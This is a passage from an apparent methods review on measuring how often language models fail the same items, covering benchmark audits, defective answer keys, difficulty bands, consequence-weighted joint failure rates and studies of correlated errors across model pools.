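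Measuring difficulty with a separate reference pool doesn't solve the problem, because the reference models also get marked wrong on defective items. If the hard band holds the 100 items with the lowest success rates, it will probably include all 30 defective ones. Item response theory won't reveal them either, because it assigns them a very high difficulty, and both models' failures then match its predictions.

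OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) shows that many of the items that look hard can be defective. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks, each scored by running hidden tests on the model's code. OpenAI reviewed 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). These made up 16% of the benchmark, even though three experts had reviewed every task before it was included. Some hidden tests required details that the task never mentioned, such as a function with a particular name, and others checked for features that the task hadn't asked for.

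Models sometimes pass a flawed task because they were trained on its solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. For one of them, its written reasoning included a parameter, memorized from the software's release notes, that the tests required but the task didn't specify. If one model has memorized such a detail and another hasn't, the evaluator will record a disagreement in correctness between two programs that may be equally good.

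### The correction to Chen's study of 67 models

Chen's study, which supplied the example of two pools with identical pairwise scores, is a clear case of false joint failures. In June 2026, Chen reported that all 67 models, from 21 providers, had failed the same 17 (5.2%) of 330 questions from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. The models' pairwise correlations had predicted that all of them would fail only about 2.3% of the questions, and Chen took the excess as evidence of a blind spot that pairwise scores could not detect.

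In September, Chen corrected the finding that every model had failed the same 17 MATH-500 questions on the study's web page, *When every model is wrong at once, no ensemble can win* (2026). An audit had traced 16 of the failures to grading defects and the other to a truncated answer, which left no MATH-500 question that every model had failed. Some reference answers, such as "x=5" and "864 inches²", were in a form that no response could match.

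The audit changed the other results too:

| Test | All-wrong items first reported (withdrawn where changed) | After the audit |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 17 of 330 | 0 of 330 |
| MATH-Hard, harder problems of the same kind | 13 of 298 | 0 |
| Competition programming | 5 of 63 | 0 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science, without answer options | 10 of 79 | 0 of 54 |
| MMLU-Pro, answered directly | 1 of 124 | 1 of 124 |

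The audited results also have no all-wrong items on AIME, a mathematics competition, or on GPQA with its answer options. Chen added special checkers for programming problems that accept several correct outputs. Without the answer options, ten GPQA questions were all-wrong, and most of these could not be answered in that form. Chen therefore screened the questions before collecting new answers, which left 54. Raters judging the one remaining MMLU-Pro question blind considered it ambiguous.

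The 95% confidence interval for the all-wrong rate extends to about 1.1% when there are none in 330 questions, and to 6.6% when there are none in 54. The GPQA result also depends on how strictly the five judges marked the answers. Under the strictest rule, which required all five to agree, every model failed the same four of the 54 questions. Even if all 67 models rarely fail the same question, two of them may often do so.

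The grading faults also affected questions outside the all-wrong group. The top score on MATH-500 was 83.6% in June and 98.8% after the audit. Every model therefore had at least 54 errors in June, and the best model now has four, so at least 50 of its results changed from wrong to right. At most 17 of these could have been on all-wrong questions. On the rest, at least one other model had received credit in June when this one had not, so the June data also contained false correctness disagreement.

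Before the correction, the pairwise scores underestimated the observed all-wrong rate, and the gap grew with the size of the pool. A real blind spot would produce the same pattern. Chen notes that the pattern reveals a common cause but can't identify it, which reading the 17 questions could do. The mistake also mattered in practice because the all-wrong rate caps the accuracy of any method that picks one model's answer. Chen now argues that the cap is close to 100% on these tests, and that the main obstacle to combining models is knowing which one to trust on each question.

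### Error rates in widely used benchmarks

Recent audits have found defects in many well-known tests. Vendrow and colleagues checked samples from 15 older benchmarks by reading every question that at least one of several strong models got wrong. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* covers SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. The corrected version came out in June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists the changes.

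| Benchmark | Items covered | Defective | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 350 | 42% | Epoch AI |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | about 30% | OpenAI |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 that o3 often failed | 59% | OpenAI |
| HotpotQA (reading) | 250 | 29% | Vendrow and colleagues |
| TabFact (tables) | 200 | 15% | Vendrow and colleagues |
| SVAMP (school mathematics) | 300 | 10% | Vendrow and colleagues |
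| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 300 | 9% | Vendrow and colleagues |
| MMLU high school mathematics | 270 | 0.7% | Vendrow and colleagues |

The rates are not directly comparable. The SWE-bench Verified audit covered only tasks that o3 often failed, so 59% is a poor estimate of the rate across the whole benchmark. Vendrow and colleagues didn't read questions that all their models got right, so their figures are lower bounds. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) later found more defects in both GSM8K and MMLU high school mathematics.

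When models are strong, a small share of defective questions can cause a large share of their errors. Defective questions caused 48% of the models' errors on GSM8K and 77% on SVAMP, but only 5% on MMLU high school mathematics. Truong and colleagues report that correcting GSM8K moved DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second place.

Wrong keys were far less common than badly written questions in the 14 text benchmarks that Vendrow and colleagues checked. Of 3,062 questions, 310 were contradictory, ambiguous or otherwise flawed, while 26 had a wrong answer that could simply be replaced. Automatic grading also causes errors. Truong and colleagues inspected 100 GSM8K questions as scored in Stanford's HELM project and judged about 30 invalid, nearly all because of the grader. For one question about the price of ice cream, the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00".

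### Auditing a test

The audit starts with every item that all the models failed, read alongside the models' full answers because a fault in the grader doesn't show in the question or the key. Chen's correction suggests also reading items that most models failed, and items where two models gave the same answer in different forms but only one got credit.

Statistical methods can help find other suspicious items. On a sound item, models that do well on the rest of the test should usually do better than weak ones. Truong and colleagues looked for items that didn't fit this pattern and sent the 50 most suspicious in each of nine benchmarks to experts, who confirmed flaws in up to 84% of them. They recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. The method can't assess an item that every model failed, because it needs some models to succeed and others to fail. Language models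 can also search for defects. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that inspects tasks one by one for gaps in the instructions, hidden requirements of the software environment and limited grading rules.

An audit limited to failures can only lower the count of joint failures. It misses wrong answers that were marked correct, which may happen because the grader accepts bad answers or the key contains a mistake that the models share. The engineers who reviewed SWE-Bench Pro considered weak tests, which let incomplete solutions pass, the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark. The evaluator therefore also needs to check a random sample of the items marked correct.

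Suppose two models are both marked wrong on 60 of 1,000 items and both marked right on 900. A review of all 60 finds that 25 were not real joint failures, including ten items that have no right answer. In a random sample of 150 of the 900 apparent successes, both models were actually wrong on three, which suggests about 18 missed failures among all 900. Without the ten unanswerable items, the joint failure rate is (60 − 25 + 18) / 990 = 5.4%, compared with 6% before the audit. Checking only the failures would have given 35 / 990 = 3.5%. The estimate of 18 is imprecise, since the true number could plausibly be from 4 to 52, but it is better than assuming there are none.

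Reviewers should judge the sampled items without seeing the models' answers. Otherwise, a reviewer who sees five models agree on a wrong answer may conclude that the key is at fault. For questions with short answers, it is best to hide the key at first too. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and formed their own view from the task, the tests and the reference solution before they could consult the automated analysis or the models' attempts. OpenAI sent disagreements and uncertain cases for further review.

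A second person should label the same items independently, and the evaluator should report how often the two labels match. For a large test, a language model can be a cheap second labeller, as it was for Khan and Misri. It should come from a different family than the models under test, and the evaluator should use its objections only to choose items for people to review. If it makes the same systematic error as the tested models, it may flag correct keys as wrong on the items where those models fail together.

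Once the reviewers have settled on what is wrong with an item, the evaluator can decide how to treat it:

| Finding | Treatment |
|---|---|
| The key is wrong | Correct it and score every model again |
| The grader rejects right answers or accepts wrong ones | Fix the grader and score every model again |
| Several answers are defensible | Accept all of them, or report the item separately as ambiguous |
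| No answer is right, for example because a figure is missing | Leave it out of joint failures and report how many such items there are |
| The key is right and the item is hard | Keep it |
| Reviewers can't agree | Keep it, and give the score with and without it |

An item with no right answer may still reveal a failure. One GSM8K question mentions ten cattle stalls at the start and twenty later. If the models will face muddled questions in use, they ought to point out the contradiction, and two models that both give a confident number have both failed. In that case, the evaluator can keep the item and record "cannot be answered" as the key. The evaluator has to apply this rule to all such items and set it before anyone sees which models it favours.

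After correcting the keys, the evaluator needs to recalculate the difficulty bands as well as the scores, because items with repaired keys may turn out to be easy. The report should give the joint failure rate and correctness disagreement in each band before and after the audit, and the number of items corrected, removed and left in dispute. Publishing the corrected test as a new version of the old one also helps. In *Every Benchmark is Broken*, jonathanpgabor observes that new versions of benchmarks often contain entirely new tasks, and proposes releases that only repair known faults, so that evaluators need to rerun models only on the changed tasks.

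### Keeping hard items that people dispute

Deleting every disputed item saves time, but it can also remove sound items, because people are more likely to dispute difficult items, on which even experts make mistakes. Suppose that two models are both marked wrong on 60 of the 200 items in a hard band, and reviewers dispute 40 of those 60. If closer examination shows that 15 of the 40 are defective, deleting all 40 would also remove 25 sound items.

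| Items removed | Joint failure rate in the hard band |
|---|---|
| None | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| The 15 defective items | 45 of 185 (24%) |
| All 40 disputed items | 20 of 160 (13%) |

Deleting every disputed item would cut the rate by more than half, mostly by removing genuine failures.

Many flagged items prove to be sound. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. The engineers judged 249 of them broken, and a separate review by AI agents and a researcher judged 200 broken. In the audits by Truong and colleagues, at least eight of the 50 suspicious questions in each benchmark had no confirmed flaw. Defective items are often worth correcting and keeping. Of the 147 FrontierMath problems with errors, Epoch AI corrected 135 and removed 12.

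Models also share some failures on questions that people find easy, and when most models fail such a question, its answer key could look wrong. Vendrow and colleagues kept one such question, about someone who stirs coffee with a pen, which turns out to be a bad idea "because it got full of ink". Most of the models they tested answered incorrectly when asked whether "it" refers to the pen or the coffee.

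## Scoring joint failure by difficulty and by consequence

Once the items have difficulty grades and an audited answer key, an evaluator can count the joint failures in each difficulty band, then weight them by the harm they would cause.

### A table with one row per band

Suppose two models, M and N, answer 1,000 items that have been sorted into three bands using a reference pool. For a pair of models, the all-wrong rate is the joint failure rate.

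| Band | Items | M right | N right | Exactly one right | All wrong (95% interval) | Same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 600 | 98% | 97% | 4% | 0.5% (0.1–1.5%) | 0.3% |
| Medium | 300 | 85% | 80% | 21% | 7% (4.4–10.5%) | 4% |
| Hard | 100 | 45% | 40% | 31% | 42% (32–52%) | 30% |
| All | 1,000 | 88.8% | 86.2% | 11.8% | 6.6% (5.1–8.3%) | 4.4% |

The hard band contains a tenth of the items but 42 of the 66 joint failures. N is least reliable as a backup for M in this band, even though correctness disagreement is highest there. It is right on only 24% of M's errors in the hard band, compared with 53% in the medium band and 75% in the easy band.

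The last column matters to anyone who trusts an answer because both models gave it. Over the whole test, M and N agree on 860 items and are right on 816 of them (95%), but on hard items they agree on 57 and are right on only 27 (47%).

For a larger pool of models, the evaluator can average correctness disagreement over all pairs and also report the pair with the lowest value. The last column then gives the share of items on which every model chooses the same wrong answer.

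Models often answer differently when asked again, so one run may not be enough. Tieman and Markou ran each model five times per question and compared every run of one model with every run of the other, which makes 25 pairings. If M gives a particular wrong answer in three runs and N gives it in two, both give it in 3 × 2 = 6 pairings, or 24%. The last column shows the average of such rates over the questions. Tieman and Markou's own score divides by the pairings in which at least one model is wrong, so it is higher than the rate per question asked.

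### The limit on choosing one model's answer

If every model is wrong on an item, any rule that returns one of their answers is wrong too. This applies to a majority vote, to a router that picks a model for each question, and to a system that tries a cheap model before an expensive one. Their accuracy cannot exceed 100% minus the all-wrong rate. For M and N, the limit is 93.4% on the whole test and 58% on hard items.

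Chen also notes that such a rule can improve on the best single model by at most that model's error rate minus the all-wrong rate. In the example, the maximum gain over M is 11.2 − 6.6 = 4.6 percentage points overall and 13 points on hard items. To gain that much, the rule would have to pick the right model every time exactly one of them was right.

Real rules often fall far short of the limit. In the Colombian law test, the majority vote fell about 14 percentage points short. Chen tested all 455 groups of three from 15 models on MMLU-Pro questions, and a majority vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the best model in the group. Chen also tested four routers on a mix of easier benchmarks. The best router captured about 9% of the possible gain, with a confidence interval that included zero. One of the four sent every question to the best single model. The mix included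 MATH-500, where Chen later found grading faults, so some of the gain the routers missed may not have been real.

The limit doesn't apply if a model can write a new answer after reading the others. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested teams of models that do this on medical advice. Its NOHARM benchmark has 100 cases based on real questions from doctors to specialists, plus ten altered versions of each case that call for the same advice. Teams that mixed models from different companies scored 2.6 percentage points higher than models reviewing their own work. But the choice of final reviewer mattered more, and some teams did no better than the best model alone. A system that declines to answer or passes the item to an expert can also avoid harm on an item that every model fails.

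### Intervals and sample sizes

A band may have no joint failures only because it has few items. If none of its n items is a joint failure, the upper end of the two-sided 95% exact interval for the joint failure rate is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or about 3.7 / n.

| Items in the band | Highest joint failure rate compatible with observing none |
|---|---|
| 30 | 11.6% |
| 100 | 3.6% |
| 300 | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.4% |

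An evaluator needs 368 items with no joint failures to bring the upper end of the confidence interval for the joint failure rate below 1%. Resampling the items can't produce this limit, because if the original sample has no joint failures, every resample will have none either.

M and N both fail on 42 of 100 hard items, so their true joint failure rate on such items could plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 52%. The accuracy limit, reached by choosing a correct answer whenever either model gives one, could therefore be anywhere from 48% to 68%.

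When two pools are scored on the same test, the comparison should be paired. Suppose that one pool has 42 joint failures on the hard items and the other has 35, and that 30 items are joint failures for both. That leaves 12 items on which only the first pool fails jointly and 5 on which only the second does. If the pools were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 14% of the time, so the difference of seven is weak evidence that the second pool is better.

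Error consistency needs even more items. Its confidence interval spans about 0.2 even with 400 items, so Klein and colleagues recommend using at least 1,000 and keeping accuracies around 75%, and no higher than 90%. When accuracy is near 100%, some resamples contain no errors by one of the models. Error consistency is then zero, which biases the estimate downwards. Klein and colleagues also re-examined a comparison of 52 vision models with people, and found that every model's interval overlapped its neighbour's. In Brain-Score, which ranks models by their resemblance to the brain, any of the top ten models on error consistency could have ranked second.

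This makes error consistency hard to use band by band. M and N are too accurate in the easy band, and the hard band has too few items. In the hard band, their error consistency is 0.37, with an interval from roughly 0.18 to 0.55. Simple counts of joint failures are easier to interpret in both bands.

Versions of the same item tend to give similar results, so they carry less information than the same number of independent items. In NOHARM, results for versions of the same case had a correlation of 0.5 to 0.85. By the standard formula for clustered samples, the 1,100 items carry about as much information as 115 to 185 independent ones. Wu and colleagues account for this by resampling whole cases, with all their versions, when they calculate confidence intervals.

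### Pools of different sizes

Adding a model can lower the all-wrong rate but never raise it, because an item counts only if every model fails it. A pool of five models can therefore look safer than a pair even if its models are no more different from one another than the two in the pair.

Chen illustrates this with a simple formula. A share π of items defeats every model, and on the rest each of m models fails independently with probability α:

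all-wrong rate = π + (1 − π)α^m.

If π is 5% and α is 20%, each model is wrong on 24% of items. The all-wrong rate is 8.8% for two models, 5.8% for three and 5.03% for five, and it never falls below 5% however many models are added. The items behind an apparent floor may also have wrong answer keys, as they did in Chen's first results for MATH-500.

To compare pools of different sizes, an evaluator can average the all-wrong rate over every group in the larger pool that is the same size as the smaller pool. A pool of ten contains 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. If the user will run only two models, the rate for that pair is the one to report.

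### The consequence-weighted joint failure rate

Difficulty bands leave out how much harm a failure would do. To include it, the evaluator gives each item a consequence weight w. A second factor, r, corrects for how often that kind of item occurs in use. It is the kind's share of items in use divided by its share of the test. Then

consequence-weighted joint failure rate = sum of w × r over jointly failed items / sum of w × r over all items.

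Pairs H and E from the earlier 1,000-item example each had 50 joint failures, all on hard items for pair H and all on easy items for pair E. Suppose a failure on a hard item does 50 times as much harm as one on an easy item, and the mix of items in use matches the test, so r is 1. The weights of the test's 100 hard and 900 easy items then add up to 100 × 50 + 900 × 1 = 5,900.

| | Joint failures | Cost of joint failures | Weighted rate |
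|---|---|---|---|
| Pair H | 50 | 2,500 | 42.4% |
| Pair E | 50 | 50 | 0.8% |

The correction for use can change these figures a lot. If only 1% of items in use are hard, r is 0.1 for hard items and 1.1 for easy ones, so pair H's cost falls to 250 per 1,000 items and pair E's rises to 55. Pair E is still the better choice, although it now has eleven times as many joint failures as pair H. Pair H has the lower cost only if fewer than about one item in 450 is hard.

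Weights can also depend on which wrong answer the models give. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had a radiologist label every answer option on 200 radiology questions. The labels record whether acting on a wrong option could plausibly lead to meaningful harm, delay or serious mismanagement. Two wrong answers to the same question can therefore have very different weights. If the models in a pool give the same wrong answer, the evaluator uses that answer's weight. If they give different wrong answers, the evaluator can use the weight of whichever answer the system would return. It also helps to calculate a separate weighted score for cases where the models give the same wrong answer.

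### Where the weights come from

In medicine, evaluators can start from established severity scales. Wu and colleagues asked three doctors to rate each possible action in a case from 1 to 9, using the World Health Organization's definitions of harm. A rating of 1 means that taking the action could cause severe harm, and 9 means that omitting it could cause severe harm. An error counts as severe only if all three doctors rated it so. Mild, moderate and severe errors have weights of 1, 8 and 24.

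Wu and colleagues chose those numbers because small changes to them had little effect on the ranking of models. This is useful, but it doesn't show that a severe error is 24 times as harmful as a mild one. The doctors' ratings add uncertainty too. The study reports 95.5% agreement on whether actions were appropriate, but it counts ratings of 7, 8 and 9 as agreement, even though they correspond to mild, moderate and severe harm.

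Engineering tests can weight items by what a rule protects. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) gives life-safety questions a weight of 3, compliance questions 2 and general questions 1.

Where the harm is mainly financial, the weight can be a sum of money. Banks calculate the expected loss on a loan by multiplying the chance of default, the amount at risk and the share of that amount they would lose. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, adapt this for AI systems that take actions by multiplying the chance of a harmful action, its severity and its "blast radius", or how far the harm spreads. A consequence weight needs only severity and blast radius, because the test already measures how often models fail. A wrong figure that costs £40 to correct has a weight of 40 in one customer's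 statement and 400,000 in a template for 10,000 customers.

Nagaraj and Lee treat irreversible harm separately. They assume that review can't intercept an irreversible action, so the error itself has to be prevented. In a weighted total, however, enough improvement on trivial items can offset an irreversible failure. An evaluator can avoid this by counting joint failures on irreversible actions separately and setting a maximum for them.

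Many tests have no natural scale of harm, so Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, used comparisons. Language models looked at four questions at a time and picked the ones where a wrong answer would have the most and least serious consequences. A statistical model turned these choices into a penalty for a wrong answer on each of 15,000 questions, from 0.07 to 105. The comparisons determine only the ratios between penalties, so Lei and colleagues had to choose the unit. They set the median penalty at 2, against a value of 1 for a right answer.

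Comparisons are probably easier for language models than absolute scores. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), which uses a panel of models to grade harm in medical answers, cites a study by Nasser in which agreement between different models' absolute scores was only 0.04, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In UtilityBench, the models' combined ranking had a correlation of 0.71 with one from 25 postgraduate students. However, several of the models that judged the severity of errors were also among the 20 under test, and a model may underrate the severity of errors it tends to make.

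Weights from a general benchmark may not suit a particular job. Lei and colleagues asked the judges to imagine an ordinary adult relying on the wrong answer, but a pharmacist might catch an error that a patient would act on. *HALF* (2025), a framework for testing fairness, weights severe, moderate and mild areas of use 3:2:1 and adjusts an application's level to its setting. Translation counts as severe, for instance, if the text is a medical consent form or an asylum application.

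People who know the job, including what happens after a mistake, should therefore set the weights. They should do so before anyone sees the results, so that nobody can choose weights to favour a particular pool.

### Testing other weights

People who agree that one error is worse than another may still disagree about how much worse. It is therefore useful to find out which weights would change the ranking. Pair E costs less than pair H whenever a hard failure is worse than an easy one, so the exact ratio doesn't matter. Other comparisons are closer:

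| | Severe joint failures | Mild joint failures | Cost at 3:1 | Cost at 10:1 | Cost at 24:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool X | 10 | 60 | 90 | 160 | 300 |
| Pool Y | 14 | 20 | 62 | 160 | 356 |

Pool X is the better choice only if a severe failure is more than ten times as bad as a mild one. A hospital or a bank can judge whether that is true more easily than it can decide whether the exact ratio should be 20 or 24.

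Lei and colleagues ran a similar test on the penalty for refusing a question that a model could have answered. The ranking of the 20 models hardly changed with penalties from 0.5 to 4, changed more noticeably at 8, and was substantially different at 16 and above. As the penalty rises, the scoring shifts from favouring cautious models to favouring models that attempt more questions.

Weights may make little difference because they are too similar. In the construction test, the 3:2:1 weights changed the error rate by about 4%, when the most they could have changed it was about 17%. Errors were slightly concentrated on the safety questions in 71 of 97 runs, but for 87 of the 95 runs with full records, the uncertainty interval included zero concentration.

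### What severity-graded tests have found

Models with similar accuracy can make errors of very different severity. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) graded the answers of 21 open-weight models to 10,000 questions on a severity scale from 0 to 4. Differences in error rate left 64.5% of the variation in severity between models unexplained. The kinds of error also changed with severity. Failures to retrieve a fact correctly made up 71% of mild errors, while fabrications made up 39% of severe ones.

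In UtilityBench, three models answered between 60% and 61% of the answerable questions correctly, but their scores after accounting for costs ranged from 0.75 to 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1. Part of this gap comes from how often each model declined to answer the other half of the questions, which had no proper answer. For the same reason, an evaluator of a pool of models should record refusals separately from wrong answers. If M refuses and N gives a dangerous answer, neither has solved the item, but M's refusal at least warns the user.

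Wind and colleagues came closest to measuring joint failure by severity. They tested 34 models, as well as four groups of three models that decided by majority vote. All three members chose the same wrong option on 5.9% of questions when they answered from memory, and on 6.5% when they had retrieved reference material. On average, the groups were less accurate than their best member.

Harmful errors were also concentrated on a few questions. On each of the 15 riskiest, between 18 and 33 of the 34 models chose a high-risk option when answering from memory. These 15 questions make up 7.5% of the test but account for at least a third of all high-risk errors. Wind and colleagues picked them using the same results, which exaggerates the concentration somewhat. But with an average high-risk error rate of 12%, chance is very unlikely to explain why 33 models made such an error on the worst question.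 Any three models would include at least two that did.

Asking the same model again would often not have revealed the danger, because models repeated high-risk errors almost as consistently as right answers. On a consistency scale from 0 to 100, Wind and colleagues found an average of 94.9 for right answers and 87.8 for high-risk errors. Giving the models a short explanation that a clinician had written to support the right answer helped much more, reducing high-risk errors from 12.0% to 2.6%. That is a best case, since writing such an explanation requires already knowing the answer.

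In NOHARM, 20 language models and four specialised clinical tools gave advice with the potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Doing nothing would have had that potential in 37%. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a necessary test. Omissions are a particular problem for people who compare two models, because if both leave out the same test, nothing in either answer shows that it is missing.

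### Disagreement that changes a decision

Another approach is to count a disagreement only if it would lead someone to act differently. Du, Ngo and Wu (2024) define disagreement this way for models that predict probabilities, in *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making*. The decision-maker takes the action with the lowest expected loss under a model's prediction, and two models disagree if their predictions lead to different actions.

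Suppose a hospital treats a patient if the probability of illness is above 50%. Predictions of 49% and 51% are nearly the same but lead to different decisions, while 60% and 95% both lead to treatment. The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. If missing an illness is nine times as bad as treating someone unnecessarily, the hospital should treat anyone whose risk is above 10%. Predictions of 49% and 51% then lead to the same decision, but 5% and 15% lead to different ones.

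Du and colleagues also show that making models agree can do harm. In an example with eight patients, an existing method adjusts two models until their probabilities match, and their predictions become more accurate overall. But the adjustment changes one patient's recommendation from no treatment, which was right, to treatment.

Disagreements over a single forecast can matter a great deal. In *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (2026), 332 similarly accurate models forecast electricity demand in Queensland, Australia. Of these, 165 predicted that demand would peak that evening and 167 predicted the following morning. A grid operator deciding when to have extra power available would have to choose between the two times.

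In other settings, frequent disagreement may have little effect. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) studied 19,545 applications to a selective US university. Two similarly accurate models scored every applicant from 1 to 10 and gave different scores to 73.2% of them. Admissions officers saw only one of the scores, chosen at random. Showing officers the higher score raised an applicant's chance of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. But the result is compatible with effects from about −0.2 to 1.1 points, and only about 4% of these applicants were admitted, so a moderate effect remains possible.

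People can also ignore disagreement that would have helped them. In a trial by Wu and colleagues, 101 doctors had an AI assistant for some of their cases. They often left out appropriate recommendations that the assistant made. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, they would have scored higher than either they or the assistant did.

An evaluator can measure the effect of a second model by comparing the decisions people make with and without it. Suppose the second model changes 40 decisions, 25 from wrong to right and 15 from right to wrong. The number of correct decisions rises by 10, but if two of the newly wrong decisions have a weight of 50 and all the others a weight of 1, the second model prevents 25 units of harm and causes 113.

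Consequences also determine how reliable an answer must be before a system should return it. Lei and colleagues give a right answer a value of 1, a wrong one a cost L and an unnecessary refusal a cost C. If the answer has probability p of being right, its expected value is p − (1 − p)L, while refusing is worth −C. Answering is therefore better when

p ≥ (L − C) / (1 + L).

With L = 50 and C = 2, an answer has to be at least 94% reliable to be returned. When M and N agree, they are right 95% of the time over the whole test but only 47% of the time on hard items. A system that used the overall figure would therefore return answers to hard items that it should have sent to a person.

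### The price of weighting

Large weights make a score depend on fewer items. A standard formula from survey sampling gives the number of equally weighted items that would carry about the same information:

effective number of items = (sum of w)² / sum of w².

For pairs H and E, the effective number of items is 5,900² / 250,900 ≈ 139, although the test has 1,000 items. The 100 hard items carry 85% of the total weight, so the 900 easy ones add little. Milder weights reduce the effective number less. For 1,000 items split equally among three levels, it is about 857 with weights of 1, 2 and 3, and about 566 with weights of 1, 8 and 24.

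Pair E had no joint failures on the 100 hard items, but its true rate there could be as high as 3.6%. A rate of 3.6% would add about 180 per 1,000 items to the cost of 50 from its failures on easy items. Pair E would remain far better than pair H, but the 50 alone makes it look safer than the evidence supports.

The best remedy is to test more of the items where failure has the most serious consequences. If the 1,000 items were half hard and half easy, the evaluator would use r to restore the mix found in use. The weights would be 50 × 0.2 = 10 for hard items and 1 × 1.8 = 1.8 for easy ones, and the effective number would rise from 139 to 674. With 847 hard items and 153 easy ones, the weights would be nearly equal and the effective number would be close to 1,000, but the easy band would have few items. The extra hard items also need to be new cases, since rewording existing ones would add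 much less information.

### Bands or a single number

A table of joint failure rates by band lets readers apply their own weights and see which results depend on only a few items. A single weighted score hides this detail, so organisations with different priorities can't easily reuse it.

Scoring by difficulty alone can hide serious failures on easy items. If there are enough items, the evaluator can also divide each difficulty band by consequence. Each cell below shows the number of joint failures out of the number of items.

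| | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2 of 720 | 4 of 80 |
| Hard | 50 of 160 | 12 of 40 |

The joint failure rate is 0.75% across the easy band but 5% on that band's high-consequence items. Smaller cells also have wider intervals. For the 40 hard, high-consequence items, the rate is 30%, with an interval from 17% to 47%.

A single number can still be useful when someone has to choose between many pools or set a target for an automated system. Even the ordinary joint failure rate implies a choice of weights, because it counts every failure equally, so a missed allergy matters as much as a missed crossword clue. The evaluator can publish the counts for every cell first, then the weighted rate with its interval, the weights used, and the weight ratio at which the ranking would change.

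## Where disagreement between language models has been found to fall

The largest studies of disagreement between language models report totals for whole tests. Several smaller studies from 2026 also divide the items by difficulty or type of task, or count how many models got each item right, so they show more about where models fail together.

### Totals from hundreds of models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compares every pair of models on two public leaderboards. Stanford's HELM had results for 71 models on 14,042 questions with four options each. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. A Hugging Face leaderboard had results for 349 models on 12,032 questions, most with ten options. The rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

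More accurate models were more likely to give the same wrong answer when both were wrong. According to the study's regression for HELM, two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer on about 60% of the questions they both get wrong. If both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the rate is about 74%. Sharing a developer added 2 percentage points on HELM. On the Hugging Face leaderboard it added 7, and sharing a base architecture added another 8.

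Models from different companies can make the same errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 were both wrong on about 22% of the HELM questions, and on those questions they gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. Comparing their answers would have revealed almost none of these joint failures.

The same study simulated a labour market in which 20 firms each picked one of 20 models at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants that model ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, whereas firms with unrelated preferences would have left out only 0.3%. Part of the gap exists because some firms picked the same model.

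Goel and colleagues also found that CAPA scores rose with capability. They had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the answer key. Each judge gave higher scores to models whose multiple-choice answers resembled its own, even after accounting for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, accepted 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). When they trained strong models on answers written by weaker ones, the strong models gained more on tasks where the two models differed more.

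Neither study's main result shows whether the shared errors come from the models or from the questions. Jo and colleagues found that most of the similarity in such leaderboard data disappears once the baseline allows for differences in question difficulty. The two findings are compatible because, as models improve, they stop failing the easier questions, and their remaining errors fall on questions that are hard for nearly all models or have a wrong answer key.

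Wrong answer keys could produce the trend on their own. Suppose, for example, that 3% of questions have a wrong key, and that two models both give the true answer to those questions and are marked wrong. Suppose also that their answers match on a third of the other questions they both get wrong.

| | Really both wrong | Marked wrong because of the key | Same answer when both are marked wrong | Same answer marked wrong, share of all questions |
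|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker pair | 27% | 3% | 40% | 12% |
| Stronger pair | 3% | 3% | 67% | 4% |

The stronger pair appears to share far more of its mistakes, but its real mistakes are no more alike. The last column also matters to anyone relying on such a pair. The chance that both models give the same wrong answer can fall even as their errors grow more alike, because the models make fewer of them.

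### More disagreement and more joint failure on harder items

Liu, Ram and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models*, trained small models together so that each could learn from problems that only the other had solved. To see how many such problems there were, they gave 500 competition problems from the MATH data set to two pairs of models with between 1.5 and 4 billion parameters. Their published rates correspond to these counts:

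| | Both right | Exactly one right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B | 282 | 87 | 131 |
| Phi-4-mini and Qwen3-4B | 294 | 76 | 130 |

If the models had failed independently, we would have expected about 61 joint failures for the first pair and 56 for the second. The observed counts were more than twice as high. When one model failed, the other model in the pair was right only 21% to 26% of the time.

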